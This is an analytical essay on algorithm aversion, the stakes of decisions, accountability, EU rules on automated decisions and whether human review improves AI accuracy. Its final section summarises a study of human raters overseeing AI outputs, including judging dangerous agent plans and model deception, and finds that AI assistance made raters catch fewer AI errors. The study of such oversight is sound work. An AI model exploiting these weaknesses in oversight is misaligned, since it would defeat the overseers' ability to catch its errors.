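Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, call the mixture of services a major weakness of the earlier work. Their follow-up used one decision and changed only its consequences. They asked 150 students to imagine being managers at a large company that needs outside advice on a complex decision. In the scenario, a respected management consultant succeeds in 60 out of 100 such cases, and a specialized computer program succeeds in 70.

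Half of the students read that the decision would barely change turnover and profit. The other half read that success would improve both significantly, while failure would reduce them dramatically and could end the company. Everyone earned €1 if the decision succeeded and nothing if it failed.

The table shows how many chose the consultant. The figures for other faculties come from subtracting the business students from the total.

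| Students | Minimal consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 13 of 75 (17.3%) | 23 of 75 (30.7%) |
| 99 business students | 6 of 52 (11.5%) | 17 of 47 (36.2%) |
| 51 students from other faculties | 7 of 23 (30.4%) | 6 of 28 (21.4%) |

The overall difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 27 points. This p-value slightly understates the evidence, because Filiz and colleagues had predicted the direction of the difference, and a test for a difference in that direction alone would give about 0.03.

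The result among business students looks much stronger (p = 0.008), and Filiz and colleagues suggest that these students may be more familiar with such decisions. But their hypothesis concerned all students, and among the others the consultant was less popular when the consequences were serious. That reversal is based on 13 people and may well be chance, but it means that the whole effect comes from the business students. Stakes might matter more to experienced managers than to the public if familiarity explains the stronger result. If the stronger result is due to chance, the true effect is probably smaller than 25 points and closer to the overall 13.

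The students' own pay did not rise with the stakes. Choosing the consultant cost a student an expected 10 cents in both groups, even when the imagined danger was the collapse of a company. A chance to win €100 instead of €1 could have made students take the choice more seriously, even though, as Filiz and colleagues explain, each student saw only one version and so could not have noticed a difference in pay. The experiment therefore shows how people choose when someone else faces the danger, but not how they would choose with their own money or health at risk.

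The two experiments together make it fairly likely that higher stakes modestly reduce people's willingness to use an algorithm. Both come from the same university, used mostly young students and gave the algorithm the same 10-point advantage, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. Even when the stakes were high, half of the students chose the algorithm for the serious services, and 69 percent chose the program when the company's survival was in doubt.

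### Stakes and the kind of task

A much larger project found the same pattern, although stakes were not its main subject. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarizes six experiments with over 56,000 participants and reports that people tended to rely on algorithms for less consequential tasks. People also relied on algorithms more for objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, than for subjective ones, which seem to call for intuition.

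One of those experiments suggests that the kind of task can matter more than the stakes. Castelo and colleagues compared how often people clicked on advertisements for advice from a human and from an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1 percent clicked on the human version and 0.5 percent on the algorithm version. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8 and 1.6 percent. Bad financial advice can cost someone their savings, while a bad match may waste only an evening, yet people avoided the algorithm much more for dating. Organizations may therefore meet resistance to algorithms even where errors do little harm.

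Moral content may matter too. Utz, Wolfers and Göritz, in *The Effects of Situational and Individual Factors on Algorithm Acceptance*, asked 1,127 German adults about several scenarios, including how to distribute ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Preference for an algorithm was lowest in the scenario with the most moral weight. In that scenario, according to a press release from IWM, the research institute in Tübingen where Utz works, people who imagined being the physician were more willing to get a first assessment from an algorithm than people who imagined being the patient.

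In the other scenarios, the change of role made no clear difference, so the evidence about stakes is mixed. The physician and the patient face the same decision with the same possible death, so the difference between them depends on who would suffer, not on how serious the case is. Because a decision about ventilators is both more serious and more of a moral question than most, comparing it with other scenarios cannot separate the effects of seriousness and morality.

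The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that found a similar pattern. People generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but less so when the decision had little personal relevance. When they only judged the advice's content, they had no clear preference. The students in the two German experiments decided for imaginary customers and an imaginary company, so they might have resisted the algorithm more if the decisions had affected their own lives. The association advises organizations to use human advisors where stakes are high, which would please customers but could lower accuracy where the AI is better.

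### Reactions after a serious error

Stakes might also affect how harshly people judge an algorithm that has already failed. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, had people read about John, whose job or mortgage application had been wrongly rejected by a human or an algorithm. The consequences for John were mild in some versions and severe in others. The main analysis covered 709 people.

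On a five-point scale, people found the error less acceptable when an algorithm made it (2.59) than when a human did (2.81). They were also more inclined to stop using the algorithm (3.38) than to fire the human (2.44). Severe consequences made people feel worse about the error, whoever had made it, but did not widen the gap between the algorithm and the human. The one exception was that people were less keen to retrain the human when the consequences were severe, while their wish to improve the algorithm stayed the same.

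This null result does not contradict the German experiments. Renier and colleagues measured reactions to an error that had already happened. Someone can be equally annoyed by an algorithm's small and large errors but still be more reluctant to choose it when a large error is possible. Also, only about a quarter of the participants read about a human, so a modest difference in the gap would be hard to detect. The study is still evidence against the idea that every response to algorithms becomes more hostile as the stakes rise.

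### Real money and the effort of checking

The serious consequences in these studies were imaginary. Other researchers have raised the stakes by paying people small amounts for correct answers. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in 40 real speed dates wanted to see their partners again. People made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some earned a flat $1.50, and others earned $1.50 plus 10 cents for each correct final answer.

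The bonus had no significant effect on trust in the model, which Yin and colleagues measured by how often people changed their predictions to match the model's and how much they said they trusted it. A perfect score would have earned a $4 bonus, which is large compared with the $1.50 flat fee but hardly high stakes. Yin and colleagues warn that an effect might appear when doctors make life-or-death decisions. Their experiment shows that ordinary incentives don't make people turn away from an AI, but it provides little evidence about more serious stakes.

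Higher rewards did reduce automation bias in a different task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they gain from a correct answer. They tested this by having people find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In the experiment on rewards, the 114 participants agreed with the AI's wrong answers less often when a correct answer paid more.

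The two results are consistent if the reward makes people put more effort into checking the AI's advice in both tasks, because checking reliably reveals errors only in the maze task. A person can trace the AI's route through the maze to see whether it reaches the exit, but studying the facts about a stranger's date for longer may not show whether the AI's prediction is right.

Another of the maze experiments supports this account. When Vasconcelos and colleagues added explanations to the AI's answers, 340 people followed its errors less often in difficult mazes but not in easy ones. Explanations save a lot of work only when the maze is hard. So in the clinic, reminding the doctor how dangerous a wrong potassium result can be may achieve little if checking it takes ten minutes. Showing the patient's earlier results next to the new one would make the check much quicker.

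Accepting fewer wrong answers is an improvement only if people keep accepting the right ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers forced people to think before accepting an AI's answer, for example by making them wait for its explanation. People accepted fewer of the AI's errors but also fewer of its correct answers. In terms of the cost rule, higher stakes may raise both the share of errors a reviewer catches and the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils.

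Checking more and refusing more are easy to confuse because both reduce agreement with the AI. A doctor who checks an urgent result and accepts it if it is right is still using the AI, while a manager who hires a consultant before hearing the AI's recommendation can no longer benefit from it. The evidence that higher stakes increase refusal comes mainly from choices like the manager's. Once people have seen the AI's answer, higher stakes seem to make them more careful when they can check it and to change little when they can't.

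### Whether refusal at high stakes is a mistake

In the German experiments, the case for the algorithm is simple. Suppose success is worth S to the person choosing and failure is worth F. The algorithm's advantage in expected value is

(0.7S + 0.3F) − (0.6S + 0.4F) = 0.1(S − F)

The algorithm's advantage is positive whenever success is better than failure, and it grows as more depends on the decision. Caution also favors the algorithm over the expert, because a person who dreads failure sets its value, F, very low, which makes the advantage larger.

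On these terms, refusing the algorithm is a mistake that does the most damage where the stakes are highest. Filiz and colleagues call this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion". The increase in refusals at higher stakes causes only part of that damage. If 49.3 percent of people in serious cases choose an expert who fails 10 more times in every 100 decisions than the algorithm, their refusals add 4.9 failures per 100 decisions. At the 29.2 percent refusal rate for less serious cases, they would add 2.9. Most of the extra failures in serious cases would therefore occur even if the stakes had no effect on what people choose.

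People might reasonably refuse the algorithm if they doubt that it is right 70 percent of the time. Outside the laboratory this doubt is often sensible, since a vendor's test cases may not resemble the buyer's. But doubt about accuracy cannot by itself explain why people refuse more at higher stakes. If someone believes the algorithm's success rate is q, its advantage over the expert becomes (q − 0.6)(S − F). They should then choose the algorithm if q is above 60 percent and the expert if it is below, however serious the decision.

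Doubt could explain the pattern only if it grew with the stakes. It might have done so in the 2023 experiment, because the serious services included driverless cars, which many people considered unproven. The visible cards guaranteed the students' own odds, but a student could still have doubted that a real driverless car would do better than a driver. Doubt is much less likely to have differed between the groups in the follow-up, because both read about the same program, with the same success rate for "such decisions", and answered a control question about that rate.

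People also show little sign of generally disbelieving accuracy figures. In the speed-dating experiments, people trusted the model more when its stated accuracy was higher, and this effect became very small only after they had seen the model get 55 percent of its predictions right. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of people trying to detect deception, found that stating an accuracy of only 50 percent increased trust compared with stating none, which suggests that people believe these figures too readily, if anything.

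Surveys of consequential uses give similar results. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner asked a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about algorithms that predict credit default, reoffending, suitability for a job and health behavior. Most underestimated how many errors such algorithms make, and were willing to accept even fewer than they estimated. People who overrate an algorithm and still find it inadequate are not rejecting it because they underestimate its accuracy. They seem more likely to be comparing it with a goal, as Dietvorst proposed, than with the person who would otherwise decide.

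Better information about accuracy may therefore help less than one would hope. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used familiar analogies to explain an AI's stated accuracy. People understood it better but did not necessarily rely on the AI more appropriately.

Fear of a rare disaster is a better defense, because it would grow with the stakes. A success rate measures how often something fails but not how badly. If the algorithm fails 30 times in 100 and the expert 40, the expert is still the better choice when the algorithm's failures are on average more than a third worse. A human driver's typical failure might be arriving late, while a student might imagine a driverless car failing by hitting a pedestrian. A recipe can't cause a comparable disaster, so someone with this fear could reasonably accept the algorithm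 for recipes and refuse it on the road.

The 2023 experiment fixed the students' pay but not how bad a failure would be for the customer, so it cannot rule this out. The follow-up comes closer to ruling it out because it described the consequences of an unsuccessful decision in the same words for the consultant and the program. Students could still have imagined that the program's failures would be more extreme, but nothing in the instructions suggested it. If the difference between the groups is real, this fear alone probably does not explain it.

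An organization can investigate whether the fear is justified. If the clinic's doctor misfiles one result in 50 and its AI one in 200, the doctor is the safer choice only if the AI's errors are on average more than four times as harmful. The clinic can check this by looking at what happened after each kind of error. Filiz and colleagues suggest instead advertising medical and investment algorithms in neutral words that do not dwell on the general risks. That might increase use, but it would work just as well for an algorithm whose rare failures are disastrous.

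Uncertainty about an AI's accuracy is also a stronger reason to refuse it when one choice covers many decisions. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that an AI succeeds 75 percent of the time and a 10 percent chance that it succeeds only 25 percent of the time. For a single decision, its overall chance of success is 70 percent, which is better than an expert's 60 percent. Over 1,000 decisions, the expert fails about 400 times. The AI probably fails about 250 times, but there is a 10 percent chance that it fails about 750 times. An organization that could survive 400 failures but not 750 has a sound reason to prefer the expert or to start with a small trial. The students faced only one decision, so this reason did not apply to them.

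People may also value something other than the outcome. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) describes automated decisions as an exchange in which people give up control to get better results. People can want to keep control even when they judge the odds correctly, and they might reasonably want it more when the decision matters more. But a wish for control cannot explain the German results, because the students gave up the decision whichever option they chose. A consultant, unlike the program, can answer for the advice if the company fails.

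## Why important decisions keep a responsible person

Wanting someone to answer for a decision is a reason to involve a human even if the human is no more accurate than the AI. A company whose consultant gives bad advice can demand an explanation, refuse to pay and perhaps sue. It can do none of this to a program, although it may be able to sue the vendor. People may also need to contest a decision, want to keep control of it, or want someone to consider their particular case. Some of these needs require a person to approve each decision, but others can be met more cheaply.

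### Answering for a decision and contesting it

A doctor who could lose a license over a missed potassium result has a strong reason to read results carefully, and the patient has someone to question afterward. An AI has no license, money or reputation to lose. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) observe that people may also think, on moral grounds, that a human ought to decide on bail, asylum or a criminal sentence, even if an algorithm would decide better. They suspect that this belief is sometimes an unexamined rule of thumb, and they suggest showing people how much accuracy they give up by following it. That may persuade someone who doubts the algorithm's accuracy, but it should not persuade someone who thinks a court owes a defendant a judge who has to defend the sentence.

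However, somebody can answer for a decision without having approved it. A clinic can accept liability for every result its AI misfiles, much as a carmaker answers for faulty brakes that no manager inspected. The clinic chose the AI and decides how much checking to pay for, so it can do more than any one doctor to reduce the errors. It can also buy insurance. But a liable organization may lack a person who knows the case and can explain it to the patient. Accountability is therefore a good argument for naming someone with authority over the AI system, but a weaker one for requiring a person to approve every result.

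An appeal lets the person affected supply facts that the AI lacked, for example that a debt on a credit record belongs to someone with the same name. Appeals are also a form of selective review that takes little staff time, because the people affected pick out the doubtful cases. But they miss many errors. Suppose a lender's AI wrongly rejects 50 applicants. If a fifth of them appeal and the reviewer corrects 60 percent of those mistakes, only six people get the right decision. Nobody appeals against a loan that the AI wrongly granted. An appeal also can't help a patient whose dangerous blood test the AI has filed as normal, because the patient doesn't know there is anything to contest. The clinic has to check for hidden errors like that itself.

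### Wanting to keep control

Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that people may value choosing for its own sake, want credit or blame for the result, or want to learn by practicing. A retiree may enjoy picking investments while knowing that an automated adviser would earn more. This is reasonable if the retiree values the enjoyment more than the lost income. Other people find such decisions stressful and are glad to hand them over, so feelings about choosing can also produce algorithm appreciation.

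The human in the loop is rarely the person affected by the decision, which weakens control as an argument for keeping one. Like the students in the German experiments, a patient gives up the decision whether another person or an AI makes it.

Schaap and colleagues ran three experiments that separated the wish for control from the preference for a human. Participants chose between a human expert and an algorithm, either of which could give them the final say or act without asking. In the investment experiments, each came with a promised return of 3 or 21 percent. In the dating experiment, each found suitable matches with 75 or 95 percent accuracy. The table shows the average preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

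| Experiment | Participants | Algorithm's results: worse, then better | Algorithm gives the final say: no, then yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 211 | 2.57, 4.97 | 3.49, 3.99 |
| Investment of a real £1 | 210 | 3.07, 5.11 | No significant difference |
| Imagined dating | 210 | 2.89, 4.19 | 2.66, 4.36 |

Control barely mattered for investing, but for dating it mattered more than a 20-point difference in accuracy. The investment result partly reflects the numbers chosen for the study, since few people would give up a return seven times as large to keep control. Participants also had only £1 at risk, and someone investing a pension might care more about control.

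In the dating experiment, people slightly preferred the human when both options gave them equal control. But when only the algorithm gave them the final say, the average preference was 5.55, well toward the algorithm. So for personal decisions, an organization may gain more acceptance by giving the final say to the customer than to an employee.

Professionals want control too. Sunstein and Gaffe describe experienced specialists who resist an algorithm because accepting it would imply that their expertise is not unique. A cardiologist with 20 years of practice might be right that experience beats the algorithm, or might find the alternative too unpleasant to believe. The clinic can't judge this by the doctor's confidence, so it has to compare the doctor's results with the algorithm's.

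### Wanting one's own case considered

Patients often worry that an AI will treat them as an average case. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) summarize their 2019 experiments on this worry in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*. Participants were less likely to use a health service from an AI than the same service from a human provider. They would also pay more to switch from an AI to an equally good human than to switch the other way.

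Longoni and her colleagues attribute the reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", the belief that an AI overlooks what is unusual about a person. Several of their experiments support this explanation. The reluctance disappeared when the AI tailored its care to the individual, when participants chose for someone else, and when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision.

In another experiment, participants chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy (81, 84 or 87 percent) and price ($20, $40 or $60). The researchers estimated how much each feature affected a provider's appeal. Being an AI lowered its appeal by 29.8 points on average. Accuracy was the next most important feature, with a value of 26.5, and price mattered far less. But the penalty for being an AI varied widely among participants, with a standard deviation of 52.2 points. If their views followed a bell curve, about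 28 percent would have favored the AI at equal accuracy and price.

In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) objected that the 2019 paper overstated patients' resistance to AI. They reexamined three of its experiments, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. When the AI had the better record, participants' average preference was between 4.64 and 5.97 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference and higher scores favored the AI. Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always refuse an AI. Both sides agree that the data show patients prefer a better AI to a worse doctor, but less strongly than they prefer a better doctor to a worse one.

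Part of the worry about uniqueness is about accuracy, and the clinic can test this part by measuring the AI's errors on unusual patients. People may also exaggerate how unusual they are. *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* found that people underestimate how many others share their moral profile, which leads them to expect that an AI would misjudge them. Patients also understand doctors' reasoning less well than they believe, and Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, traced resistance to medical AI partly to this false sense of understanding. Better information could reduce all of these worries, but a patient may still want to tell a person what is wrong and have that person respond.

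Patients value a doctor's presence. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imaginary visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits with randomly chosen features.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in the chance of choosing the visit |
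|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 percentage points |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 points |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | No approval | 11.1 points |

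Respondents valued a clinician's presence about as much as improving the AI from worse than a general practitioner to equally good. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* also found that people were more willing to use an AI device when they learned that a health professional would oversee it.

*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, however, found that patients were no more willing to use an AI when their doctor promised to explain its advice and take it into account in the final decision. That study varied what the doctor would do, while Bracic and colleagues varied whether a clinician was there at all. Patients may care more about having a doctor in the room than about the doctor's exact role.

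These are findings about preference. A clinic could satisfy its patients with a doctor who is present but never questions the AI.

### How liability changes the review

Whether a doctor questions the AI's diagnosis depends partly on who pays when it is wrong. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models an online medical service that chooses how many doctors to employ and what share of the loss from a wrong diagnosis they must bear. The doctors then choose between quickly confirming the AI's diagnosis and making their own. The main example has 50 patients an hour and a loss of $2,000 per wrong diagnosis.

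| | Confirm the AI's diagnosis | Diagnose independently |
|---|---|---|
| Time per patient | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong diagnoses per hour | 5 | 2.5 |
| Doctors employed | 5 | 9 |

Let e be the value a doctor puts on the effort that quick confirmation saves, L the loss from an error and g the gap in accuracy between the two methods. Doctors switch to independent diagnosis when their share of the loss exceeds

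e / (L × g)

With e at $60, this comes to 60 / (2,000 × 0.05), or 60 percent. If an error cost $4,000, doctors would switch at 30 percent, because the same share would then expose them to twice the loss.

The company does best by making doctors bear 40 percent of the losses from errors. A larger share would save it more on errors, but under the model's assumptions, the legal and staffing costs of shifting liability grow with the square of the share. At 40 percent, the doctors just confirm the AI's answers, so the company gets the less accurate diagnosis even with a human in the loop.

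Independent diagnosis would prevent 2.5 errors an hour, saving $5,000. By the model's formulas, the four extra doctors and the longer waits would cost about $2,400. The doctors' effort could cancel the rest of the gain if each independent diagnosis really costs them an extra $60, so it is unclear which method is better overall. But the company doesn't make this comparison, because it bears only part of the loss from errors.

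The model also shows why making doctors liable is not enough. Five doctors who diagnose independently can see 30 patients an hour. If the company raised their liability above 60 percent without hiring anyone, 50 patients an hour would still arrive and the queue would grow by 20 an hour. The doctors could work carefully and leave patients waiting, or keep up and carry most of the cost of the resulting errors.

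Xiao chose these figures to illustrate the model and did not measure them at a real company. The most important assumption is that quick confirmation is less accurate. If it were equally accurate, g would be zero and no amount of liability would make a doctor switch. If the AI were the more accurate of the two, greater liability would give doctors more reason to rely on it. Real doctors may not know which of these is true, and may follow the AI mainly because agreement is easier to defend. Sunstein and Gaffe similarly describe an employee who defers to an algorithm's projections to avoid personal consequences if the projections are wrong.

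### What European law requires

European law turns several of these reasons into duties. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorization by EU or national law. When the exception is consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

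Because of the word "solely", a company might argue that Article 22 doesn't apply if an employee approves each decision, however quickly. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a human acts at the end of the process. But the case concerned a score passed from one company to another, and the court did not settle how much thought a reviewer inside a single company must give each decision.

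Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke, a question Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) examine in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. If it is a prohibition, a lender must qualify for one of the exceptions before it automates refusals. If it is only a right, the lender can automate them until an applicant objects, and many applicants will not know they can.

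The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft from the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 applies until those talks produce a law.

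Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organizations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop can be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a watch list, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

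These duties do not apply yet. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a May 2026 agreement set new start dates: December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses in listed areas such as employment, education and biometrics, and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

Critics argue that required oversight can protect the organization instead of the person affected. Wilson and colleagues draw on a 2022 paper by the policy researcher Ben Green on rules that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that these rules assume people can do this well, although evidence suggests they often cannot. He argues that the rules therefore create a "loophole" that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape responsibility for the harm.

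The reviewer can then become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although years of relying on automation had given them little practice for that situation.

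The law can make this worse. Wilson and colleagues note that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could have gained from claiming to have a human in the loop even if that person had nothing useful to do.

One reply is that these are objections to bad oversight, and the AI Act requires oversight that works. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the law accepts a mere signature, but it is less convincing against Green, because Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. Green proposes requiring an agency to show that an algorithm suits the task and that people can oversee it as planned, and letting the public challenge this evidence before the agency uses the algorithm.

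Another reply is that a reviewer may be worth having even if the review catches few errors, because a patient can question the reviewer and ask for another look. This is true when the reviewer can explain the decision and change it, but if the reviewer can do neither, the patient can only blame them.

Time is the easiest condition to check. The clinic's 400 daily results take six hours and 40 minutes to review at a minute each. If the clinic allows the doctor two hours, each result gets 18 seconds, and the clinic has effectively accepted that the doctor will miss errors. In Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?*, Bracic's co-author Nicholson Price warns that health systems should not assume clinicians will even be available, let alone have the training, time or skill to oversee an AI at each visit.

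Reviewers also need information beyond the AI's answer, such as the patient's earlier tests and current drugs. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, 79 percent of clinicians agreed that understanding how an AI produces its output increases their trust in it, but only 47 percent agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights. Explanations that raise trust are useful only if they also help clinicians notice the AI's mistakes.

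The clinicians in that study also wanted the authority to override the AI, but formal permission may not be enough. If a manager questions every override but never an approval, the doctor soon learns that agreeing is safer. The clinic can avoid this by reviewing a sample of both, and by letting the doctor hold a result without first proving that the AI is wrong.

Even a reviewer with all of this will miss some errors. The clinic should be responsible for those errors, because it knew roughly how many to expect when it chose the AI and set the doctor's workload. The doctor should be responsible for approving results without reading them, or for ignoring a warning that a careful colleague would have noticed.

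## Whether human review makes the result more accurate

A clinic that is responsible for the errors its reviewer misses needs to know whether the review reduces errors. It can compare a doctor using the AI with the doctor alone or with the AI alone, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the doctor is right 80 percent of the time, the AI 90 percent, and the doctor with the AI's help 86 percent. The AI has made the doctor more accurate, but the clinic would have fewer errors if it used the AI alone.

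Complementarity means that a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. A clinic that is legally required to keep a doctor does not need complementarity, because any improvement on the unaided doctor is a gain. But a clinic deciding whether to pay a doctor to review an AI's output should compare the combined result with that of the AI alone.

### Results from 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Effect sizes are in Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

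Humans and AI together did better than either alone when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Organizations usually consider dropping human review in the second case, when the AI is already more accurate.

One set of experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, including the two below.

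| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | At least one right, if errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column is calculated by multiplying the two error rates. For fake reviews, the person and the AI would both be wrong in 0.45 × 0.27, or 12 percent, of cases. Both tasks probably left plenty of room for improvement, but people achieved it only with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling a program that is better at it.

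The results also depended on the kind of task. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is too large to be. When people create something with an AI, the person and the AI can each do the part they are better at. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

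The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations because the better of two measured scores is partly luck, and an organization doesn't always know beforehand whether its staff or its AI will do better. This probably matters most when the two scores are close and is unlikely to explain a loss as large as 0.54. A more serious limit is that in over 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are much weaker evidence about a person who can only stop an action.

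### Newer AI systems

The AI systems in those experiments are old. Most classified or predicted things, and few were generative models, which write text or produce images. The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI alone (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new studies. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers.

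| Comparison | Experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 | Generative AI, as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so the second is close to an independent test of the first. But only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, and the −0.35 comes only from those. The agents may also have misread some papers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

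The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so most of the models in it are weaker than those of late 2026. Better models could make human review look even worse, because they raise the score that the combination has to beat and outperform people on more tasks. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

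People can improve accuracy even when the AI is more accurate than they are. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes teams in which people answered questions with help from AI systems. People alone got slightly more than a third of the answers right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. Always picking the best AI on the team for each question would have got about three quarters right. The teams got 81.7 percent. Only 7.7 percent of final answers differed from both AI responses, so people rarely insisted on an answer of their own. The teams may have done well because recognizing a correct answer is often easier than producing one, as it was for the people who checked an AI's route through a maze.

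### The reviewer's two errors

A reviewer can follow wrong advice, which lowers the share of AI mistakes they catch, or reject right advice, which raises the share of correct outputs they spoil. The cost rule includes both shares. Helping reviewers avoid one error can easily make the other more common.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of human raters and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 3,957 questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is being deceptive. The most common answer among three unaided raters was right 62.5 percent of the time, and Sonnet was right 65.3 percent of the time. The raters and the model often failed on different questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78 percent of the time.

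Shi and colleagues then showed raters up to three candidate answers from the AI, each with a short reason. To discourage raters from deferring to the AI, they put the answers in random order and hid its confidence.

| Raters' accuracy | Without help | With the AI's candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| When the AI was right | About 76% | About 84% |
| Overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |

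Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the raters corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, about a fifth compared with more than a third when they worked without it. On detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7 to 81.2 percent. In a second method, the AI split each question into parts and left the uncertain ones to the raters. This method would have seemed successful to an organization that measured only the raters' overall accuracy, which rose to 64.5 percent, but it reduced corrections by almost as much as the first method.

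Using confidence scores to choose between the human and the AI answer did not help much either. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, the best such rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the better source alone. The questions were unusually hard for AI, because Shi and colleagues left out datasets on which their test models scored 70 percent or more. In easier work, AI would make fewer errors for people to correct.

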